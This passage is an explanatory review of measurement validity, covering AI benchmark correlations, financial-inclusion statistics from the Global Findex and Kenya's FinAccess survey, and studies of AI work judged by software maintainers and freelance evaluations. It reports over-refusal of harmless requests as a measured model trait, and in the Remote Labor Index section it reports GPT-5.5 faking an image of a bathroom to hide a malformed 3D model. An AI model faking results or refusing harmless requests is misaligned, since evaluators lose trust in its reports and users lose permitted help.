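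*Safety, or Just Capability?* also shows how small samples can mislead. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed less safe on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks (correlation −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. With seven models, a correlation at least as strong as −0.64 occurs by chance more than one time in ten.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

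*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applies the comparison to far more benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. The researchers labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias, according to what its developers said it measured. They then ran 53 models on all 56 benchmarks. If the labels are right, benchmarks with the same label should rank the models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks with different labels do.

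The researchers first removed eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. Four were too easy to distinguish between the models. In the other four, the scores depended on whether a model used the expected format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, were to reply with a single word, but the correct answers to 52 of its 1,000 questions were two-step routes such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions could not get these questions right, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

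Among the remaining benchmarks, those for the same capability mostly agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks for other capabilities. A reasoning benchmark ranked models much as a knowledge benchmark did, and only summarisation benchmarks ranked them differently. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they had the same label. Two bias benchmarks might rank the same models in unrelated or opposite orders. Because "bias" may cover several properties, the researchers do not conclude that these benchmarks are badly made.

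They also compared answers to individual questions on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them in two ways using item response theory. One version gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. The measure of accuracy was the probability that a prediction rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities improved it by the following amounts:

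| Pair of benchmarks | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| One of knowledge and one of reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two of the same capability | 0.012 |
| Two of the same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One of refusal and one of over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating knowledge from reasoning therefore helped no more than separating two benchmarks of the same capability. The clearest distinction is between refusal and over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so they do well on refusal benchmarks and badly on over-refusal benchmarks. Over-refusal benchmarks thus capture something that refusal benchmarks miss, as their developers intended. The two kinds of benchmark need not measure separate traits, because a single trait, caution, could raise one score and lower the other. The version with one ability cannot represent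 that.

Two benchmarks correlated more strongly with benchmarks for another concept than with benchmarks for their own. One was BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Developers often report its accuracy score as their only measure of bias, but the score's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was on average 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95 percent range 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

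The accuracy score also includes questions whose passage contains the answer. Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capability of 0.77 for these questions and −0.37 for the ambiguous ones, so the unambiguous questions may explain much of the link with reasoning.

DecodingTrust-Fair was the other benchmark that did not agree with those meant to measure the same thing. In this test, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from a list of attributes such as sex, race and education, and its score falls if the predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of actual income gaps may therefore score worse. DecodingTrust-Fair scores correlated more strongly with scores on knowledge benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, but the correlation with knowledge benchmarks was negative.

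Scores can also agree because they were produced in the same way. BBQ's results for gender were closer to its own results for race than to other benchmarks' results for gender. Across the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format (multiple choice, exact matching or a language model as judge) predicted agreement about twice as well as sharing a concept. When the researchers grouped benchmarks only by whether they used a language model as judge, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement. So two refusal benchmarks might agree partly because they use the same kind of judge.

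The main results held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. But the researchers did not adjust for general capability, which might make all capability benchmarks look alike even if each also measures something distinct.

### One general ability

Many leaderboards list maths, coding and reasoning in separate columns, as if these abilities were unrelated. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls this assumption naive and compares it with the opposite assumption, that a single general factor produces everything the benchmarks have in common.

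The evidence for a strong general factor is good. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70 percent, although two more factors passed the comparison with random data. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) puts models on a single scale of capability and compares it with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Across 69 models, the scale's correlation with LMArena's ranking was −0.70, which is negative because the best model has rank one. Since LMArena doesn't use a fixed set of questions, this agreement is unlikely to come from similar test items.

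Benchmarks may be good measures of general capability even if they are poor measures of the abilities in their names. In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If every pair of benchmarks had these correlations, 68 percent of the variation in a maths benchmark's scores would be common to all benchmarks, 11 percent would be specific to maths, and 21 percent would be specific to that benchmark.

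On these rough figures, almost any benchmark can show whether a new model is better overall than one from two years ago. It is much harder to tell which of two equally capable models is better at maths, because only about a third of the variation in maths scores that overall capability doesn't explain (11 out of 32 points) would reflect mathematical ability. A buyer would need several maths benchmarks or a trial on the actual work.

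The strength of a general factor also depends on which models the researchers compare. Among children aged 3 to 15, foot size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks likewise correlate more strongly when the models span many years. One benchmark in its data covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank these two in the same order. Krakauer (2026) adds in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has. A strong general factor therefore doesn't mean that any particular model can do everything.

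For language models, size may play the part of age. Kearns analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. The tasks had an average correlation of 0.64, and ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, with 72 percent of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns suspected that this factor was mostly a stand-in for size and built a model with two stages:

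ability = w × log(size) + other differences between models
score = loading × ability + measurement error

The weight w differs from one ability to another. Before applying the second equation, Kearns adjusted the scores for guessing and for the way they level off near 100 percent. The error term accounts for a task's quirks, such as confusing wording, which principal component analysis would count as ability.

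In this model, three factors replaced the dominant one and accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. The first was strongest in simple counting and reading formulas, the second in tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third in puzzles that require keeping track of several steps.

Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size, but the results only partly support this. Size accounted for less than half of the variation in the dominant factor, and removing its effect lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. An analysis that used the adjusted scores but left out size divided the variation almost identically (41, 37 and 14 percent), so the adjustment, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have split the factor.

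Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task the model had not seen. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The improvement over principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it came from one task. Including measurement error is sensible, but this test doesn't establish that it produces better estimates of ability.

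Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one early study found three and another found only one, and it attributes the difference partly to tests that were not diverse enough. The analyst's choice of method can also affect the result. According to *One Capability or Many?*, a common technique that forces factors to be uncorrelated hides a general factor by spreading it over several factors.

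Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* asks why a general factor exists. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, so improving that ability helps with all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

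Models score high on a second, much weaker component in the data if they are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at maths. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because the component is only borderline statistically significant.

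The answer matters most for tasks that no benchmark covers. In the deep world, a high general score is a good reason to expect a model to do well on them, while in the contingent world it shows only that developers improved what they were working on. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for the models.

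## Surveys of use and financial health after the account is opened

Surveys can also ask account owners whether they use their accounts and whether they could pay for an emergency. The answers provide criterion evidence. If account ownership is a good sign of financial inclusion in the full sense, most owners should use their accounts, and owners should be better able to pay for an emergency than people without accounts.

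### Inactive accounts

In the Global Findex, an account is inactive if it had no deposit, withdrawal or digital payment in the past year. Klapper and colleagues report that 8 percent of account owners in low- and middle-income economies had only inactive accounts in 2024. The figure was 16 percent in India and 4 percent in the other economies combined. By this test, account ownership is a good indicator of account use in almost all of these economies.

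The rate is low partly because the Findex leaves out unused mobile money accounts. In these economies, 57 percent of adults have a bank account but no mobile money account, and only these adults can be counted as inactive. Inactive owners make up 6 percent of all adults, so about 11 percent of this group (6 out of 57) are inactive.

A smaller fault has the opposite effect and overstates inactivity. In China and five other economies, where Gallup used a shortened questionnaire, account owners count as inactive unless they made a digital payment or used a card or phone to access their account. Someone who only deposits cash at a counter would therefore be counted as inactive.

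These figures describe account owners, but news reports often apply them to accounts, as in Business Today's *One in six bank accounts in India remains inactive* (2026). Since active owners may also have idle accounts, the share of idle accounts in India could be well above 16 percent.

In 2021, 35 percent of account owners in India had inactive accounts, compared with 5 percent elsewhere. Rediff's *35% Bank Account Holders Had Inactive Accounts* (2025) presented the 2021 figure as news when the latest Findex report came out. India's fall from 35 to 16 percent is hard to reconcile with what Klapper and colleagues say about low- and middle-income economies, where the average inactivity rate, 6 percent of adults, is similar to the 2021 average.

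In 2021, 78 percent of Indian adults had an account, and 35 percent of those owners had only inactive accounts, which is 27 percent of Indian adults (0.35 × 78). India has a little over a fifth of the adults in low- and middle-income economies, so its inactive owners alone would have made up about 6 percent of all adults in those economies (0.22 × 27). Including inactive owners in the other economies brings the share to about 9 percent of adults, or 12 percent of account owners.

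Average inactivity has probably fallen by about a third since 2021, mostly because of India, where Klapper and colleagues report that it fell among both women and men. The World Bank may have revised its 2021 data on inactivity, as it seems to have done for ownership. It originally put worldwide ownership in 2021 at 76 percent, whereas BIIA's *Financial inclusion at record high but 1.3 billion still unbanked*, which summarises the new report, gives 74 percent. But the revision to inactivity would have to be very large for the average to have stayed the same.

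### The dispute over the 2017 survey

The World Bank announced from its 2017 Findex survey that 69 percent of the world's adults had an account. In *Is Financial Inclusion Stalling?*, Rhyne and Kelly (2018), of the Center for Financial Inclusion at the non-profit Accion, called this headline "deeply misleading" because a fifth of account owners had not used their accounts in the past year, and only 48 percent of adults in developing countries had an active account.

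Rhyne and Kelly also considered one transaction a year a very soft test of activity. They pointed out that since 2014 the share of adults in developing countries who saved through an account had fallen from 22 to 20 percent, borrowing had hardly grown, and people were no better able to find money for an emergency. The one encouraging change they found was in digital payments, where the share of adults using them had risen from 32 to 44 percent.

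Quartz's *Nearly half of the world's population still doesn't use a bank account* reported that active ownership worldwide rose only from 52 to 53 percent between 2014 and 2017, and that inactive accounts made up more than 80 percent of the total gain. These figures are correct as net changes, but they do not show that the new accounts were the inactive ones, because some people may have abandoned old accounts while others started using new ones.

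CGAP published a two-part reply, *Is the Glass Half Empty or Half Full?* It agreed that accounts mean little if people don't use them, but argued that most countries had made progress that couldn't be seen in the averages. In developing countries, 25 percent of account owners were inactive, but the share was 16 percent excluding India, where 48 percent were inactive. Among the 87 countries with data for both years, inactivity fell in 46, rose in 12 and showed no clear change in 29.

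The reply also reported figures that complicate its own argument. Mobile money providers in Sub-Saharan Africa had 338 million registered accounts in 2017, of which 64 percent were inactive. The Findex leaves these inactive accounts out, so it found that only 13 percent of account owners in the region were inactive. When they were included, 49 percent of accounts were inactive. The two rates are not directly comparable, because one counts owners and the other counts accounts. But the Findex cannot show how many Africans signed up for mobile money and then stopped using it.

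CGAP suspected that people often need time to start using a new account, and left the question to later surveys. India is the best place to check, because a government drive had opened accounts there on a huge scale. The inactivity rate for 2014 comes from CGAP's *From More Accounts to More Account Activity in India*, and the last row of the table follows from the other two:

| India | 2014 | 2017 | 2021 | 2024 |
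|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with an account | 53% | 80% | 78% | 89% |
| Owners with only inactive accounts | 43% | 48% | 35% | 16% |
| Adults with an active account | 30% | 42% | 51% | 75% |

Most of the growth in active ownership came after 2017, when most of the growth in ownership had already happened. Between 2017 and 2021, active ownership rose by 9 points while ownership did not grow. The ownership rate was therefore a poor guide to when Indians began to use accounts, although widespread use did follow.

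Some of this activity required little from the owners, because an account counts as active after a single incoming payment. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of Indian women who received a government payment digitally rose from 13 to 24 percent.

Across low- and middle-income economies, active ownership, the measure critics prefer, rose from 48 percent of adults in 2017 to about 69 percent in 2024. Total ownership, the measure they criticised, rose more slowly, from 63 to 75 percent. The share of adults who save in an account also recovered, reaching 40 percent. In *World Bank’s Global Findex 2025 shows progress on financial inclusion*, Accion still counts 1.6 billion people who have no account or only inactive ones.

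### How often people use active accounts, and who operates them

In the 2024 Findex survey, bank account owners reported how often they put money in and take it out. In low- and middle-income economies, excluding China and a few others, 11 percent make deposits weekly and 40 percent monthly. Withdrawals and payments out of the account are about as frequent. If an account had to receive money at least once a month to count as active, about half of bank account owners would have inactive accounts, compared with 8 percent of all account owners under the official definition.

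A monthly test would also misclassify some account owners. A farmer who deposits the income from a harvest and draws on it twice before the next one would fail, despite making good use of the account. The test would count a factory worker as an active user if her wages arrived every month, even if she withdrew them all the same day and paid for everything in cash. Klapper and colleagues think the factory worker's pattern is common in the Middle East and North Africa, where most bank account owners both deposit and withdraw monthly.

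People with mobile money accounts in Sub-Saharan Africa use them more often than bank customers use theirs. About 30 percent send or withdraw money at least weekly, and about 20 percent make weekly deposits. But about 30 percent of mobile money account owners in the region needed help to use their account in 2021, according to the World Bank.

In South Asia, 17 percent of people who receive government payments in a bank account rely on a relative or friend to collect the money, according to the Findex survey. Women are no more likely to do so than men. These accounts are active, and their owners may be happy with the arrangement, but someone else handles the money. In Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a quarter of people who receive government payments in an account have paid a higher withdrawal fee than they expected.

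In low- and middle-income economies, 43 percent of adults opened their first bank account to receive private-sector wages or a government payment. The share was 39 percent in 2021, according to the World Bank's *Global Findex Database 2021 survey headline findings*. These accounts are active from the first payment. A low inactivity rate is therefore weak evidence that accounts lead people to other financial services, because receiving the payment may be the account's only use.

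### Money for an emergency

To measure financial resilience, Findex interviewers ask people where they would find, within 30 days, a sum equal to 5 percent of their country's annual income per person (about $4,000 in the United States and 12,000 pesos in Mexico). They then ask how difficult it would be. The Findex counts people as resilient if they say they could get the money with no difficulty or only some.

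In 2024, 56 percent of adults in low- and middle-income economies were resilient, meaning they could get emergency money without finding it very difficult. The share was the same in 2021. The other 44 percent in 2024 could not get the money, would find it very difficult or did not give a usable answer. Since 75 percent of adults had an account in 2024, at least 19 percent of adults, or a quarter of account owners, had an account but were not resilient. CGAP's *What Gets Measured, Gets Managed* gives 55 percent as the share of adults who lacked emergency money in 2021, but this appears to be the share who could raise it.

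Account ownership grew between 2021 and 2024, and the share of adults who saved formally rose from 24 to 40 percent. There are several reasons to be cautious about concluding from the flat resilience figure that this growth did nothing for people's ability to handle an emergency.

The required sum is 5 percent of average annual income, or about 18 days' income for an average person, so it rises with national income. If everyone's income and savings grew by 10 percent, the sum would too, and the share of resilient adults would probably stay about the same. The sum is also a much larger share of a poor person's income. For someone with a quarter of the average income, it equals 73 days' income.

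The single percentage also doesn't show changes in where people would get the money. The share of adults who could draw on savings without much difficulty rose by 4 points. In East Asia, fewer people relied on extra work, and in Europe and Central Asia, fewer relied on borrowing. Nearly everyone who would use savings expects little or no difficulty, whereas about half of those who would turn to family or friends expect getting the money to be very difficult. Someone who could previously have borrowed the money and now has it in savings is better off, but counts as resilient in both years.

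The question is also hypothetical. Klapper and colleagues do not observe whether people can raise the money when they need it.

Comparing regions gives stronger evidence that account ownership can be high where financial resilience is low. CGAP's *Beyond Account Access* compares East Asia and the Pacific, where 83 percent of adults have an account and 78 percent are resilient, with South Asia, where the figures are 78 and 31 percent. Even if every resilient adult in South Asia has an account, 78 − 31 = 47 percent of adults have an account but are not resilient. So at least 60 percent of account owners there are not resilient.

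CGAP attributes much of the difference to how people use financial services. In East Asia, 41 percent of adults paid an insurer in the past year and 32 percent could draw on savings in an emergency, compared with 9 and 8 percent in South Asia. But China heavily influences the East Asian figures, and incomes there are much higher. CGAP accepts that jobs and social safety nets matter too. A comparison of two regions cannot separate these causes.

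Resilience, the ability to cope with shocks, is one of four parts of the G20's definition of financial health. The others are that people can meet their financial needs, pursue their goals, and feel satisfied and confident about their finances. The Findex has questions on each part but has not asked all of them consistently. In 2021, people could say they were not worried about money. In 2024, they had to choose their biggest worry from a list, so the 2024 answers show what people worry about most but not how many are worried.

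The 2024 survey added a question on how long people could cover their expenses if they lost their main source of income. About a third said more than two months, and 19 percent said less than two weeks. Because the question is about a household's own expenses, it is fairer to the poor than one that uses a sum based on the national average.

### Kenya's test of access against financial health

Kenya's FinAccess survey measures both access and financial health, so researchers can compare the two person by person. The central bank, the national statistics bureau and FSD Kenya, a financial-sector development organisation, run the survey jointly. Interviewers spoke to about 21,000 people for the 2024 round.

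The Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess Household Survey* found that 84.8 percent of adults had formal access, through a regulated provider such as a bank or mobile money company. A further 5.2 percent had access only to informal services, such as savings groups, and 9.9 percent had neither. The survey counts people as having access only if they had an active account in their own name in the past 12 months, so unused accounts cannot explain a gap between access and financial health.

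The financial health index has nine yes-or-no conditions, three for each of these abilities:

- managing from day to day: never going without food in the past year, being able to meet regular spending, and having a plan for income and expenses;
- coping with risks: never going without medicine, regularly keeping money aside for emergencies, and being able to raise a lump sum within three days;
- investing in the future: using savings or credit for productive purposes, preparing an income for old age, and regularly putting money aside for the future.

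An adult who meets at least six of the nine is financially healthy, according to Mwakilishi's *Only Two in Ten Kenyan Adults Meet Financial Health Standard, Survey Shows* (2025). In 2024, only 18.3 percent did. The rate was 20.7 percent among people with formal access, 5.3 percent among those with only informal access and 5.2 percent among those with none. For every 1,000 adults, these percentages give roughly the following numbers:

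| | Healthy | Not healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal access | 176 | 672 | 848 |
| Informal access only | 3 | 49 | 52 |
| No access | 5 | 94 | 99 |
| Total | 184 | 815 | 999 |

(The total is not exactly 1,000 because of rounding.)

If a government used formal access as a test for financial health, 176 of the 184 financially healthy adults, or 96 percent, would pass. But 672 of the 815 unhealthy adults would also pass, so the test would identify only 18 percent of the unhealthy group.

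The correlation between formal access and health, with each scored as 0 or 1, is

(176 × 143 − 672 × 8) / √(848 × 151 × 184 × 815) = 0.14

where 143 and 8 are the numbers of unhealthy and healthy adults without formal access. The square of 0.14 is 0.02, so the two measures have only 2 percent of their variation in common.

This correlation makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Because 85 percent of adults have formal access but 18 percent are financially healthy, the correlation would be only 0.20 even if every financially healthy adult had access. Financial health is also about four times as common among adults with formal access as among those without it. Lacking access is therefore a fairly reliable sign of poor financial health, but we can infer little from someone having it.

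Access rates can also make inequality look smaller than it is. In Kenya, the gap in formal access between men and women is less than 2 percentage points, but 22.2 percent of men are financially healthy, compared with 14.7 percent of women. Among people with disabilities, 77.9 percent have access, not far below the national rate, but only 7 percent are financially healthy.

### Falling health while access grew

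The contrast over time is even more striking. Bett (2025), in *Percentage of Kenyans who are financially healthy*, gives the health figures since 2016, and Gubbins and Heyer (2022), in *The State of Financial Health in Kenya*, give the earlier access figures:

| Kenya | 2016 | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal access | 75% | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| Financially healthy | 39% | 22% | 17% | 18% |

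Some accounts exaggerate how much access grew while financial health declined. AFI's *Kenya launches its first National Financial Inclusion Strategy* reports that access rose from 27 to 85 percent between 2016 and 2024, and Lawi (2025), in *Kenyans’ financial health raises concern as personal debt grows*, also dates the 27 percent figure to 2016. That figure is from 2006. Access had already reached 75 percent by 2016, so it rose by 10 points, not 58, while financial health declined.

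The health series is also less consistent than the access series. Cenfri's *From financial inclusion to inclusive finance* explains that FSD Kenya built the index after the 2016 survey, from questions already in it. Later questionnaires changed, and in 2024 a question about meeting regular spending replaced one about trouble making ends meet between paydays. Gubbins and Heyer report that estimates for 2021 range from 15 to 19 percent depending on the calculation. The rise from 17 to 18 percent is therefore too small to interpret.

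Two of the three parts of the index rose between 2021 and 2024, and the third fell. The share of adults who could manage from day to day rose from 45.0 to 50.2 percent, which may partly reflect the new question. The share who could cope with risks rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent, but the share who could invest in the future fell from 39.5 to 17.1 percent. The share who used mobile money daily more than doubled, from 23.6 to 52.6 percent, without a comparable rise in overall financial health.

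The fall from 39 to 22 percent between 2016 and 2019 is much larger than the spread in the 2021 estimates, and other evidence points to real hardship. Food prices rose 74 percent between the end of 2014 and the end of 2021, and food takes up over half of a typical household's spending. Median monthly income fell from 6,700 shillings in 2016 to 5,000 in 2019 and was still 5,000 in 2021. Gubbins and Heyer caution that the income figures come from a single survey question, which many farmers and traders would find hard to answer accurately.

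### What could explain the gap

In *The Financial Inclusion Statistics Conference* (2022), the Central Bank of Kenya asked how financial health could decline while access grew. Economic shocks may have outweighed the benefits of access. If formal access caused the whole difference in financial health between people with and without it, about 15 points, then the 10-point growth in access since 2016 would have raised the national rate of financial health by only 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 points. Rising food prices could easily offset a gain of that size. The decline is therefore poor evidence that accounts do not help, although it shows that wider access was not enough to protect people.

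Wealth probably explains part of the difference in financial health between people with and without access. Among the poorest fifth of Kenyans, 3.8 percent are financially healthy, compared with 40.3 percent of the richest fifth, and richer people are also more likely to have accounts. In a slide, FSD Kenya (2021) asks whether using financial services promotes financial health or is "just correlated" with it.

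Wealth alone probably doesn't explain why so few people without formal access are financially healthy. About 5 percent of them are, compared with 7.7 percent of people in the second-poorest fifth of the population. If wealth were the only cause, nearly all people without access would have to belong to the poorest two-fifths. Age and place also matter. Almost half of the people without access are rural adults aged 18 to 25, many of whom would be in a weak financial position with or without an account.

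Part of the relationship may also come from how the index is built, because some of its conditions involve financial services. One is using savings or credit productively, and a pension can help someone meet another. People with accounts can meet these conditions more easily, even if their lives are otherwise no better.

Financial health may also affect access to accounts. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of Kenyans without a bank account who said they had no money to save rose from 35 to 56 percent. Gubbins and Heyer think declining financial health helped slow the growth in formal accounts.

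Some financial services may leave people worse off. The share of adults who used loans to meet day-to-day needs rose from 17 percent in 2016 to 40 percent in 2021, and the share of borrowers who repaid nothing rose from 10.7 percent in 2021 to 16.6 percent in 2024. The central bank's governor, Kamau Thugge, blames over-indebtedness, gambling and weak consumer protection, according to Lawi. Borrowing may be a result of hardship as well as a cause, but either way a new loan can increase the use of financial services without improving financial health.

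This evidence counts against using Kenya's access rate to measure how well Kenyans are doing financially, but the rate may still be a good measure of access. Access and financial health are different constructs, so accurate measures of each would be expected to correlate weakly. If the access rate had closely followed food prices and wages, there would have been reason to doubt that it measured access.

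Kenya's strategy for 2025 to 2028 makes financial health the main outcome and sets up a working group to improve the index. Even if every remaining adult gained formal access and became as financially healthy as those who already have it, the national rate of financial health would rise only from 18.3 to 20.7 percent.

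## Observation of AI systems at work

Benchmarks need criterion evidence too. A high coding score should mean that a model writes software people can use, and a good safety score should mean that it does little harm once people rely on it. Researchers can check both by observing what models do outside benchmarks.

### What software maintainers accept

A model solves a task on SWE-bench Verified if its code passes the automated tests. In an open-source project, a developer submits a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers must also agree to merge it into the official code. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for the benchmark's tasks, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR estimates that maintainers would not merge about half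 of the solutions that pass.

Maintainers' judgements vary, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling them which were which. They accepted only 68 percent, so METR divides the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers accept a model's solutions to 34 percent of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50 percent. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 points below the test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

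The 68 percent figure comes from only 47 changes, so its margin of error is about 13 points. METR's error ranges leave this out, so they understate the uncertainty about the size of the gap. If the true figure were 81 percent, the model in the example would get 42 percent instead of 50, and the gap would still be large.

Maintainers rejected some solutions only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the reported fault or broke something else, which the tests had missed. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request after the first review.

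METR also converted both measures into a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time:

| Model | By the tests | By the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

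These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, but they suggest that the tests can mislead about rankings as well as levels. GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but ties for last in the maintainers' judgment, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score, but the difference is not statistically significant if one counts only models that were the best available at release. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a flat line fitted the acceptance rates better than a rising one, and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to tell a flat line from a slow rise, and all five date from 2025 or earlier.

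OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests can also reject valid solutions, because developers write them to check their own change. METR found this in only one of the 27 issues it checked, but with so few issues, the true rate could easily be 10 percent or more.

Later benchmarks are meant to include the missing judgement. Snorkel AI (2026), a data company, counts only "tasteful" solutions on its Senior SWE-Bench. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks, a score of 34.7 percent. Despite their equal scores, the models had rather different strengths. Of the 55 tasks that at least one of them solved, all three solved only 13, and 24 were solved by just one model.

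### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, such as ring designs, floor plans and animated advertisements. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

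The best model at the index's launch completed 2.5 percent of the projects, or six. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15, a difference that could be due to chance. The jump from six to 38 is too large to be due to chance, but it came from improvements to the test setup as well as better models. For example, the Center added a second agent that criticises the first one's work.

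GDPval, a test from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Epoch AI explains that an expert compares a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. In one set of updated results, the best model won or tied about 74 percent of the comparisons.

Both tests measure how often AI work is at least as good as a professional's, but the result was 16 percent on freelance projects and 74 percent on GDPval. The tests used different models and different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks mostly require office documents, while many of the freelance projects require design or video software, which models still operate badly. "Professional work" is too broad a construct for either percentage to measure.

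Some professional tests don't report a share of tasks at all. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* uses Elo ratings, which come from chess:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points and Muse Wonder Full has 1857, so Opus should win about 51 percent of their comparisons. Neither rating measures how much of the work an employer would accept. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 tasks from professional workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon has a pass rate of 45.9 percent and a score of 77.4 percent, presumably because the score gives credit for unfinished work. An employer who has to redo a nearly correct tax return would care more about the pass rate.

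Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, then used it on two new ones:

| | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (correlation 0.90) but overstated the new models' success by a factor of two to three. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are bad at using 3D software for the same reason AI workers are.

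Human evaluators' judgments are also a proxy, because the evaluators are not the clients and won't use the work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects in the freelance market have larger budgets and involve more hours. This is evidence about what clients ask freelancers to do, but it is weak evidence of how much a model could do alone.

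### From more code to more software

Instead of judging single pieces of work, economists can measure how much developers produce after they start using AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The average changes shrink at each step towards a finished product:

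| Measure | After adopting AI (before = 1) | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | Whether the code works or anyone needs it |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | Whether other developers want the changes |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | Whether the changes matter to users |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | Whether a project produces anything |
| Releases | 1.3 | Whether anyone uses the software |

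Excluding autonomous agents, commits rose by 140 percent, far more than the 30 percent rise in releases. The usual summary slightly overstates this gap by putting the rise in coding activity at 180 percent, a figure that includes commits by autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases because the agents cannot release software directly.

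The figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55 percent, but the total rises by 11 percent. Because AI had larger effects on less active developers, the total amount of code probably grew by less than the headline figure.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage in which both have equal weight, this gives

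output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If code and effort both start at 1, so does output. Multiplying the code by 2.8 raises output to 1.24, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26. A model could therefore keep improving on coding benchmarks with hardly any further effect on the number of releases, until it also took over some of the remaining human work.

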